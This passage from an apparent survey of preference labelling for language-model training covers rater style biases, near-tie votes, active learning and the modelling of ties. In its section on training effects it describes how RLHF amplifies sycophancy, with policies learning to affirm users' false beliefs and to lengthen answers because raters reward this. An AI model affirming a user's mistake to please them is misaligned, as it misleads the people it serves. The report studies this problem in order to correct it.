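The lawyers now chose the weaker answer more often than not. Assuming that extra length helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the researchers estimate that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both were equally long. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from just above 50% to about 63%. For the neighbouring levels of excellent and good, the estimate is 54.6%. For a majority vote to pick the excellent answer 95% of the time, a developer would need about 31 labels at the original rate of 64.2% and about 320 at 54.6%.

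Length may not explain every change of preference. The longer versions were rewritten, and some may have contained more useful analysis than the originals, so a lawyer who changed sides may have been responding to a real improvement. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

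## When style decides between similar answers

Lawyers who compared legal work often switched their preference when researchers made the weaker answer the longer one. Formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user and position on the screen can also affect a rater's choice. Surface features like these rarely decide the choice when two answers differ a lot in substance, but they often do when the substance is nearly equal.

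### Adding style to the model of choice

The gap that raters respond to has two parts. The substance gap, Δ, is the difference in accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The style gap, s, is the difference in appeal that comes from surface features. It is negative when the weaker answer has the more appealing style. If the two parts simply add up, the chance that a rater picks the better answer is

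p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + s)))

If the weaker answer has a style advantage worth 0.5 (s = −0.5), raters pick the better answer 82% of the time instead of 88% at a substance gap of 2. At a gap of 0.3, they pick it 45% of the time instead of 57%, so most prefer the worse answer. The table shows how often the better answer wins if the developer buys more votes.

| Substance gap | One rater | Majority of 25 | Majority of 271 |
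|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 31% | 5% |

Adding votes cancels out random errors but not a bias that raters share. At a gap of 0.3, the majority of 271 votes favors the worse answer 95% of the time, so the developer pays 271 times as much as for a single vote and gets the wrong verdict more often.

Style reverses the crowd's favourite more often as the gap in substance between two answers shrinks. If the gaps in substance and style are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, style reverses the favourite on 8% of pairs. If the standard deviation for substance falls to 0.5, the share rises to 25%.

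Differences in style might shrink too. A policy that has learned what raters like will write most of its answers that way, so two samples from it may be similar in length and formatting. Style differences would shrink less when the answers come from different models, as they do on public leaderboards or when a developer mixes models to keep the answers from becoming too similar.

Votes alone can't show how large the style gap is. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a model of the same form, in which each rater has a bias toward answers with some attribute, such as length. When raters judge the same pairs, their votes show how much more one rater favours long answers than another does. But if every rater's bias rose by 0.5 and the true value of length fell by 0.5, every vote would be as likely as before. The votes therefore can't show whether raters overvalue long answers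 or long answers really are better.

### Length and formatting

Ferrara and colleagues measured both cues in the MultiPref comparisons. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Raters chose the long answer about 73% of the time, or 0.99 in log-odds. Answers with Markdown, the markup for headings, bullet points and bold text, won by almost the same margin (0.98). These effects probably overlap, because formatted answers tend to be longer. Some long answers will also have won because they contained more useful information.

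The preference for length varies between datasets. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the chosen answers were only about three words longer on average. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive.

In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) scored how closely each feature tracked people's choices, from −1 (always counted against an answer) to 1 (always counted in its favour). In summaries of Reddit posts, people cared most about matching the post's intent (0.596) and formality (0.594). They somewhat disliked words that weren't in the post (−0.167).

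Language models seem to weigh style more heavily than people do. When Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o write summaries that deserved scores from 1 to 5, the higher-scoring ones were nearly always longer (0.978). In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o judged pairs of long answers and disagreed with people on 419 of them. In 248 of those, it chose the longer answer and people preferred the shorter. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people read 30 pairs and picked the Markdown version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Four of the five language models tested picked it 17 to 40 points more often than the people did. A developer who replaces human raters with a model to save money may therefore get labels with a stronger style bias.

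### Confident tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues had several models answer the same kinds of request under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves for comparison. The table leaves out refusals.

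| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' error rates come from only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so the differences among those rates could be due to chance. The gap between the researchers' rates and the crowdworkers' is much larger, and it widens as the tone becomes more confident.

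The crowdworkers probably checked few facts. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each of two answers. Checking facts in that time is hard, and a confident tone may have made checking seem unnecessary.

Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because good answers may sound more assertive.

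### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it supports what the user already thinks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, examined about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared the answers on 29 properties. They measured length by counting words and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the rest, such as friendliness and the number of errors. They then estimated how much each property affected the vote when the others were equal.

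When users had expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for it more than any other property of an answer. They paid little attention to whether an answer corrected a mistake in the request, and clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits.

Errors had less influence than one might hope. The next table puts them on the same scale as the style cues.

| Difference between the answers | Share choosing the answer with this feature | Log-odds | Source |
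|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as many words | 73% | 0.99 | Ferrara and colleagues |
| Markdown formatting | 73% | 0.98 | Ferrara and colleagues |
| Fewer severe errors | 63% | 0.53 | Li and colleagues |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52% | 0.10 | Li and colleagues |
| Fewer minor errors | 49% | −0.04 | Li and colleagues |

By these estimates, a style advantage of 0.5 would almost cancel out a severe error. The comparison is rough, because the estimates for errors control for other properties and those for length and formatting don't. GPT-4 Turbo also identified the errors, and when Li and colleagues checked its list, they agreed with about 85% of it.

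The votes date from 2023, when models made severe errors much more often. As severe errors become rarer, more choices will depend on smaller ones, which barely affected the votes. Li and colleagues and Oh and colleagues also both left out ties, where style should matter most.

### Position on the screen

Unlike the other cues, position isn't a feature of either answer. Published tests of its effect mostly use automated judges. Li and colleagues showed each pair to 32 language models in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour the answer in a particular position regardless of content. People may have a similar bias, especially when two answers are nearly tied and there is little other reason to choose one.

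A developer can turn this position bias into harmless noise by randomising the order of the answers. Suppose being on the left gives an answer an advantage of 0.2, and the better answer leads by 0.3 on substance. Raters pick the better answer 62% of the time when it is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. The average is 57%, the same as with no position effect.

Length and tone are harder to randomise, because changing them means rewriting the answer, and the rewriting may change the substance as well.

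### What training does with these labels

A reward model learns whatever appeals to raters, and training a policy on it can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's mistaken belief. It starts from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β).

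Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. The reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction, as it would if 62% of raters preferred agreement. The best policy then agrees 29% of the time at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.5 and 65% at β = 0.25. If the reference model agrees only 0.1% of the time, the best policy still agrees only 0.7% of the time at β = 0.25. Training therefore raises agreement by far fewer percentage points when the reference model already corrects the user reliably.

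With light training, the labels' effect on sycophancy depends on how raters judge pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues convert the preference on each such pair to log-odds and take the average. If the average favours agreement, the policy becomes more sycophantic. The average can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement on most pairs, for example if they favour agreement by 0.2 on nine pairs and correction by 3 on the tenth. The effect of heavier training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average.

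Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong suggestion, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

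A model that returned the highest-scoring of several samples agreed with the user more often on those questions, and less often on the rest, as the number of samples grew. Optimising the reward therefore reduced sycophancy on most questions but increased it on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistaken belief. They didn't test this, but Meta's raters wrote their own prompts for Llama 2, and voters on public arenas write theirs too.

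Training can amplify other cues too. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to answers and simulated raters who favoured some names over others by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. DPO raised the share of favoured names from about half to at least 96%. DPO on the real labels in MultiPref lengthened the average answer from 289 to 385 tokens in a half-billion-parameter model, and from 310 to 378 in an eight-billion-parameter one.

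Longer answers then make the next round of labels slower to collect. At four words a second, the extra 96 tokens in each answer would add about 36 seconds of reading to every comparison.

Raters favoured Markdown as strongly as length, but DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. A bias in the labels therefore doesn't always lead to an equal change in what the model writes.

To counter the bias, Ferrara and colleagues propose adding a bias term to the DPO formula. Choices that follow the bias then count for less in training, and choices that go against it count for more. This removed about half of the added length.

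Other corrections can go too far. One method for controlling length made the policy favour the shorter answer when two answers differed in length. At its published strength, it cut answers to 138 tokens while the share using Markdown rose to 70%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar problem in several recent reward models whose training data had been curated to remove the preference for long answers. These models sometimes scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

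### How public arenas correct for style

Arenas can't train their voters or tell them what to value, so they adjust the scores afterwards. Arena's default ranking has included a style correction since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same approach. The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + γ·z)))

Here z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is the weight that voters give to those differences. In *RSI Arena*, z covers length in tokens and the number of headings, list items and bold passages. Estimating γ together with the models' scores gives the ranking expected if every model wrote in the same style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses a version that measures length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and finds that length has the most influence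 of the style features it includes.

Correcting for style can matter a lot at the top of a leaderboard. A style advantage of 0.5 equals 87 Elo points, more than twice the 35-point gap between Arena's first and fifteenth models.

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models drew attention to the problem in April 2025. At launch, Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the arena. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which tended to give long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji. Meta had released a different version to the public. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules. The public version later placed outside the top thirty. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style alone may not explain the drop.

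A correction based on length and formatting would have caught only part of this, because it doesn't measure chattiness or emoji. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's arena, lists both as possible sources of bias, along with confident wording and response speed. It also notes that style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to that arena's votes.

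The correction can also remove too much. If longer answers are often more complete, subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality.

Arena scores can help correct reward models. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that reward models mostly ranked language models as arena voters did but overrated some that had been tuned on preferences. They added a constant to the reward scores of one such model's answers so that its predicted win rate matched its win rate in the arena, then used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs and retrain the reward models. Accuracy on the chat portion of a benchmark rose by up to 5.2 points. But the corrected reward models may also pick up the voters' taste in style.

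### Whether style is part of quality

Style is arguably part of quality. Headings help readers find what they need, a longer answer may include a detail the shorter one lacks, and someone who is upset may want support more than correction. Raters' labels don't determine how much these things should count, so the developer has to decide. It helps to know whether a stylistic cue indicates something useful, and whether raters would still rely on it if they could judge the answers properly.

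Formatting can be a reasonable basis for choosing between similar answers. The two readers in *Judging the Judges* chose the answer they would rather read and use, and they slightly preferred Markdown, though with so few pairs the true preference could be zero. Complex language may also be some evidence of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers written in complex language and 25% of those written in simple language, although this difference could also be due to chance.

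Confidence is a weaker reason to prefer an answer, since the confident answers contained at least as many errors as the others and raters caught fewer of them. Agreeing with the user is useful when they want support for a personal decision, but harmful when they have a fact wrong.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect of length, since the lawyers were judging work in their own field.

Having a source text to check against may help raters. In the summary data, they could compare each summary with a short post, and they cared most about whether the two matched. But the summaries were very short, which left little room for length to matter.

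Asking raters specific questions may also help. Hosking and colleagues compared raters who gave only an overall score with raters who first checked for a list of errors. The second group's scores tracked the errors more closely. This may be partly because people who have just marked an error feel they should lower the score to be consistent.

Giving raters more time is the remedy with the least direct evidence. No study seems to have compared how much style affects the choices of hurried and unhurried raters on the same pairs.

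A developer could run this test on a small sample by showing pairs of answers with the same content in two styles to ordinary raters and to experts who have more time and a reference answer. If the experts also preferred the longer or better-formatted version, the preference would probably be worth satisfying. Otherwise, the ordinary raters were using style as a shortcut for judging quality.

Detecting a style effect of 0.5 in one group would take about 130 judgments, or roughly 15 hours at seven minutes each. The developer could then use the better-equipped group's choices to set the bias term, which would not be possible even with thousands of extra votes from ordinary raters.

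## What a near-tie label teaches the model

Even if raters made only random errors, one label on a near tie would be weak evidence of which answer is better. Yet a standard result in statistics suggests that a reward model learns most from near ties, because they give it the most information about the size of the gap between the two answers.

### What one vote reveals about a pair

A developer who has no idea which of two answers is better faces the same uncertainty as before a coin toss, which information theory counts as one bit. If raters pick the better answer with probability p, one vote removes

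1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H(p), the entropy of a yes/no outcome, measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0 when raters are always right, so one vote is enough to identify the better output, and 1 when they guess at random, so a vote carries no information. When the gap is small, the information in a vote falls with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the information to about a quarter.

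The last column of the table converts votes into labour time at 419 seconds per vote, the average time CH-Wang and colleagues' raters took to choose between two long answers.

| Chance of picking the better answer (p) | Bits per vote | Votes for a 95% reliable majority | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 3 | 21 minutes |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 9 | about 1 hour |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | about 65 | about 8 hours |
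| 0.55 | 0.007 | about 270 | about 31 hours |

At $16 an hour, the wage in the HREF study, settling the closest of these pairs would cost about $500.

Most pairs are easier than that. On the 100 items that all four of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters judged, their agreement on the better answer had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If every pair had the same gap in quality, that kappa would mean each rater was right about 84% of the time, and five votes, taking 35 minutes in total, would settle a pair.

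A developer can also use fewer votes by stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead. At p = 0.55, a lead of 15 votes is enough for 95% reliability and takes about 136 votes on average to reach, half as many as a fixed panel needs. No procedure could reach that reliability with fewer than about 100 votes on average, because being 95% sure of a yes/no question takes 0.71 bits of information and each vote provides only 0.007.

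### Ranking two models

A developer can find out which of two models is better without settling any single pair, by collecting one vote on each of many prompts and counting how often each model wins. Such tests usually allow a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Confirming the better model's lead then takes about 190 votes if it wins 60% of them, and about 4,900 if it wins 52%. At three minutes a vote, that is about 9.5 hours of work in the first case and 245 in the second.

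*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for real model pairs, using a stricter 90% power. Most pairs with many votes on Chatbot Arena needed only a modest number, but near ties needed thousands. The paper attributes the large typical margins to selection, because comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Well-studied pairs therefore understate how many votes it takes to rank two new models of similar strength.

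Near ties also make real differences harder to detect by diluting them. Suppose a new model's answers win 75% of the votes on a fifth of all prompts and tie with the old model's on the rest. The new model then wins 55% of the votes overall, and the developer needs about 780 votes to detect the improvement. If the developer knew which prompts showed the improvement and used only those, about 29 votes would be enough.

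### Why close pairs measure the gap best

A reward model has to learn how large the gaps are, as well as which answer is ahead. Statisticians measure how much a vote helps with this by its Fisher information, which for the gap in a Bradley–Terry model is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at an exact tie, 0.19 at p = 0.75 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. After n votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

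1 / √(n · p(1 − p))

With 100 votes, this comes to 0.20 at a tie and 0.33 at p = 0.9.

Close pairs do better here because the vote share responds most to the gap when the gap is small. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises the better answer's share from 50% to 62%, but widening it from 4 to 4.5 raises the share only from 98.2% to 98.9%. If nearly everyone picks the same answer, the developer learns that the gap is large but not how large. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. Sun and colleagues' theory also favours pairs that are fairly close in quality, because errors in a reward model's predicted vote share then have less effect on the implied gap. An error of one percentage point shifts the implied gap by 0.04 at a tie but by 0.21 when the share is 95%.

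If two pairs have each received 100 votes and the first has a gap of 0.2, the developer can estimate that gap to within about 0.2 either way, which leaves doubt about which answer is ahead. If the second has a gap of 2.2, the developer can estimate it less precisely, but the order is beyond doubt.

### Ties between answers that differ

Developers usually want to learn what makes answers good in general, not just measure the gap in one pair, so p(1 − p) is only half of the calculation.

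Suppose a reward model scores answers by the number of useful points they contain, and each point adds 0.5 to the score. That value has to be estimated from votes. If two answers differ by x useful points, one vote between them gives x² · p(1 − p) of information about the value of a point, where p is the probability that the voter prefers the first answer.

| Difference in useful points | Quality gap | Raters who pick the better answer | Information about the value of a point |
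|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.66 |

The most informative pair in this example is far from a tie, with a gap of about 2.4 and 92% of raters agreeing on the better answer. At an exact tie, the two answers contain the same number of points, so no vote can show what a point is worth. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes the general rule that comparing two identical alternatives gives no information.

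A tie is useful when the answers differ in ways that cancel out. Suppose one answer contains four extra useful points, the other is 200 words shorter, and raters split evenly. The votes then show that raters value the four points about as much as saving 200 words. If nearly all of them had picked the first answer, the developer would know only that the extra points outweigh the added length, perhaps by a lot.

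How much a near-tie label teaches the model depends on why the two outputs are close. Two samples from a well-trained policy are often close in quality because they make the same points in much the same way. If raters split equally evenly on two pairs, but the samples in one pair differ a tenth as much as those in the other, a vote on the more similar pair carries a hundredth of the information. Jiang and colleagues found that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, which suggests that many of the near ties developers collect are between similar answers and so are less useful.

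### What the theory takes for granted

If the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes the raters, Fisher information measures how informative a vote is. The model assumes that the relation between the gap and the vote share is known and the same for every pair, which Thurstone doubted for English compositions. It also assumes that raters share no bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Each pair usually gets only one vote, so the model must be able to combine votes from many different pairs. During training, each label pushes up the score of the rater's choice relative to the other answer's score, with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the model predicts an even split, the strength is 0.5 whichever answer the rater picks. On an easy pair where the model already gives the rater's choice a 95% chance, the strength is 0.05. A label on a near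 tie therefore pushes ten times as hard, in an almost random direction. When 55 of 100 raters pick the better answer, the 45 votes for the other answer cancel 45 of those, leaving a net push of only ten votes.

Across a large set of related pairs, the labels' remaining effects on the model add up. In a small set, chance can easily outweigh them, and a large network may memorise which answer each rater chose.

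An experiment in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) fits this account. It compared a model trained on the original quality scores of a set of answers with one trained on scores that kept the same order but were evenly spaced, which makes the smallest gaps as large as possible. With little data, the second model ordered answers much more accurately, and its advantage was greatest on the pairs that had been closest. The difference between the two models narrowed as the data grew.

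### A test with simulated raters

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the two answers in each pair are close in quality. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the "true" quality of every answer. The simulated raters made errors according to the Bradley–Terry rule, which meant they were wrong more often on close pairs.

For each prompt, a language model wrote ten answers and the existing reward model ranked them. Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked answers in the "Similar" condition and the best and worst answers in the "Diversified" condition. They trained new reward models on the simulated choices, used each one to pick the best of 500 new answers to a prompt, and scored the picks with the existing reward model. The main experiments used 40,000 labels and six versions of small open models, with prompts from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness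 and harmlessness data.

The reward models trained on similar pairs often failed to improve the results, even though the simulated raters had no shared bias and their errors followed the rule that the theory assumes. This was probably because the answers differed too little for the labels to show what made one better.

The average gap between answers in the similar pairs was about the same as between two answers drawn at random. Developers often choose pairs at random, so Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data probably has the same problem.

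Comparing answers to different prompts worked much better. A rater might judge whether one model's explanation of photosynthesis answers its question better than another model's soup recipe answers its own. This widens the gap in quality between the two answers, because models handle some prompts better than others. Suppose the quality of answers to any one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average quality for different prompts has a standard deviation of 1. If both follow bell curves, raters will pick the better answer about 63% of the time when the prompts are the same and about 74% of the time when they differ.

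The improvement from cross-prompt pairs was largest when answers to the same prompt were alike, and it mostly disappeared when Sun and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst.

Human raters may benefit less than simulated ones from comparing answers to different prompts. Comparing a recipe with a biology lesson was no harder for the simulated raters than comparing two recipes, because they only subtracted one score from another. People would have to read two prompts and decide what a good answer to each would look like. They might also judge the requests instead of the answers, for example by preferring the topic that interests them more. A developer would need to test the method on people before relying on it.

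### When the reward model picks the pairs

To avoid paying for labels the reward model could already predict, developers can use the model to choose which pairs to send to raters, a practice called active learning. In its simplest form, entropy sampling, they send the pairs whose predicted vote share is closest to 50%.

As the reward model improves, more of the pairs it is least sure of will be near ties, because an accurate model predicts an even split when people are evenly split. The developer then sends raters the pairs they judge least reliably. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes the same problem in other kinds of labelling, where the examples a model is least sure of typically have the noisiest labels. It proposes taking each labeller's reliability into account, so that the hardest examples don't go to the least reliable people.

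Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the strongest case for sending near ties to raters anyway. They want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, and they check whether its estimate of each gap is precise enough to rule out zero. If the model estimates one pair's gap at 3, give or take 2, and another's at 0.1, give or take 0.5, the first pair's order is settled and the second's is still open. Their method sends the second pair to raters, even though its estimate is more precise.

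This can save many labels. Suppose 100 pairs each test a separate quality, and one has a gap of 0.1 while the others have a gap of 1. A method that aims for equal precision everywhere gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one needs, so its total grows in proportion to 100/0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's total grows in proportion to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the two methods scale, not actual label counts.

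The proof assumes that a fixed scoring rule explains every preference, that the relation between gaps and votes is known, and that no pair is exactly tied. If a pair were tied, the estimate of its gap would never rule out zero, and the method would end up spending the rest of the budget on it. The same could happen with a pair on which people have firm but opposite tastes. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that active learning often relies on simplifying assumptions that rarely hold when people have good reasons to label the same example differently.

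It's also doubtful that every pair is worth ordering correctly. A developer who picks an answer at random loses half the gap on average. Following one vote instead improves the chosen answer by an average of 0.01 when the gap is 0.2 and 0.23 when the gap is 1. In Zhao and Jun's experiments, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones, but the experiments don't establish how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained on it.

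### Two reasons for an even prediction

A reward model may predict an even split because it hasn't yet learned what people prefer or because people really are split. A label helps in the first case but adds almost nothing in the second. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't, and suggest choosing examples to label by their epistemic uncertainty.

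One way to tell them apart is to train several plausible models and see whether they disagree. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) turned this into a rule called BALD, which selects the questions the models disagree on most. The expected information from a vote is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy sampling would treat all three pairs in the next table as equally good choices.

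| Share of votes that plausible models predict for answer A | Average prediction | Expected information from one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Half predict 90%, half predict 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Half predict 55%, half predict 45% | 50% | 0.007 bits |
| All predict 50% | 50% | 0 |

These figures also appear in the table of bits per vote. If the models disagree strongly about a pair, one of them must be badly wrong, and a rater who finds the pair easy can show which.

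The choice of pairs should also account for how much the answers differ. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, again with simulated raters. A classical design called D-optimality performed best. It favours a batch of pairs that differ from one another in many ways and whose outcomes aren't obvious. It beat entropy sampling and was more stable from round to round. The method also worked better when the developer bought labels in small batches and retrained the reward model after each one.

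Entropy sampling improved the most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons across prompts. That makes sense if near ties are a problem mostly because the two answers are alike, since answers to different prompts can be equally good without being alike.

### Asking questions people can answer

Roboticists ran into this problem before language-model developers did. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, aims to pick the one that will rule out the most possibilities. With this method, the robot asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which would halve the range if the owner could tell the two apart.

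A robot could divide the range at the same point by offering speeds of 2 and 8 metres per second. Suppose an option loses one unit of quality for every metre per second it is from the owner's ideal speed. An owner whose ideal is 2 would pick the better of the two close speeds 55% of the time, and the better of the two distant speeds almost every time. Both comparisons test whether the owner prefers a slow robot or a fast one, but only the second does so reliably.

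Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score even to a question whose two options are identical. They recommend choosing questions by expected information instead, using the same calculation as BALD. They describe a good question as one where the robot is unsure how the person will answer but the person is sure.

Fifteen people compared the methods on two simulated tasks, and 12 did so on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-based questions easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they could tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In computer simulations, the information-based method also led to fewer wrong answers, especially in the early questions, and learned faster.

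Bıyık and colleagues could search 500,000 candidate questions for a good one, but a chatbot developer who samples a few answers from a strong policy may find that all the available pairs are close. The method also depends on an accurate model of how people choose, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If raters reliably prefer longer answers, the method will classify a pair with a large difference in length as an easy question, even though the votes may not reflect substance.

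Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot stop asking when no remaining question is worth the time or other burden of answering it. A developer could apply the same rule to preference labels. At 419 seconds per vote, a rater gives about nine votes an hour, which yields 4.6 bits if the rater is right 90% of the time but only 0.06 bits if the rater is right 55% of the time. A developer who wants at least one bit per hour would stop sending pairs on which raters are right less than about 70% of the time, even if the reward model is still unsure about them.

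## Recording ties and strength of preference

Developers can't always avoid near ties, but they can ask raters to mark them. A rater can declare a tie, or choose an answer and say how much better it is. This adds little time to each label, since even marking passages and giving reasons took CH-Wang and colleagues' raters only 9% longer. The extra label would be well worth collecting if it helped developers tell which choices to trust.

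### What raters are asked

Raters for Llama 2 had to pick the better answer, and could record a near tie only by marking their choice "negligibly better / unsure". To compare finished models, Touvron and colleagues instead used a seven-step scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Nvidia also forced a choice in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale with no tie option, though they could mark both answers as invalid. Wang and colleagues left out ties so that raters would look harder for small differences instead of avoiding a decision.

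The raters also scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two answers had equal scores, the combined preference still favoured one of them in 45.5% of pairs, so the raters seem to have found differences that the separate scores missed.

But the method for combining preferences averages only the three most similar ratings, so it can turn guesses into a preference. If three raters guess and always call the difference slight, they produce a preference 25% of the time. Four such raters produce one 63% of the time, and five always do, because at least three of their votes must match. The 45.5% may therefore include many pairs on which the raters saw no real difference.

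Forcing a choice didn't remove the ties either. Wang and colleagues first dropped 10% of the pairs because the annotators' ratings were too far apart. They then dropped 22% of the rest because the combined preference rounded to zero. About 30% of the pairs were therefore not used for training, although Nvidia had paid several people to judge each one.

Other researchers let raters say they have no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs, two people per pair. They chose "none" 20% of the time. The two raters gave the same response on 59% of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19%. On the other 22%, only one rater had a preference. These figures imply that when one rater chose "none", the other did too a little less than half the time.

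Recorded preferences also depended on how the question was asked. The same people scored every answer separately, and the preferences implied by those scores matched their direct choices on only 60% of pairs. So a single "none" is weak evidence that a pair is a near tie.

### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so a developer who wants to train on ties has to extend it. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a rater perceives the quality gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold h. The probabilities are

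P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − h)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ + h))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With h = 0, ties disappear and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

Davidson's model instead gives ties a parameter ν, which sets how common they are:

P(A preferred) = exp(Δ/2) / D

P(B preferred) = exp(−Δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D = exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + ν. The next table sets both models so that raters declare a tie on 20% of exactly equal pairs.

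| Quality gap | Ties (Rao–Kupper) | Ties (Davidson) | Better answer's share of the other votes (Rao–Kupper) | Better answer's share of the other votes (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 91% | 88% |

In both models, raters declare ties almost as often at a gap of 1 as on equal pairs. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie option makes the remaining votes more reliable, because raters withhold the votes they are least sure of. In Davidson's model it doesn't, because the better answer gets the same share of the remaining votes as it would without ties. A developer could test which model is more accurate by giving two groups of raters the same pairs and letting only one group declare ties.

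Voters on public arenas declare ties more often as the gap between two models shrinks. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that Chatbot Arena voters declared a tie in 11.4% of comparisons for the median pair of models, and in 21.1% for the median pair with close win rates.

### Discarding ties or training on them

The simplest way to handle ties is to discard them, but this wastes the time raters spent on them. If 21.1% of comparisons end in a tie, the developer has to buy 27% more comparisons to get the same number of decisive votes. Confirming that one model wins 52% of decisive votes would take about 6,200 comparisons instead of the 4,900 needed if there were no ties.

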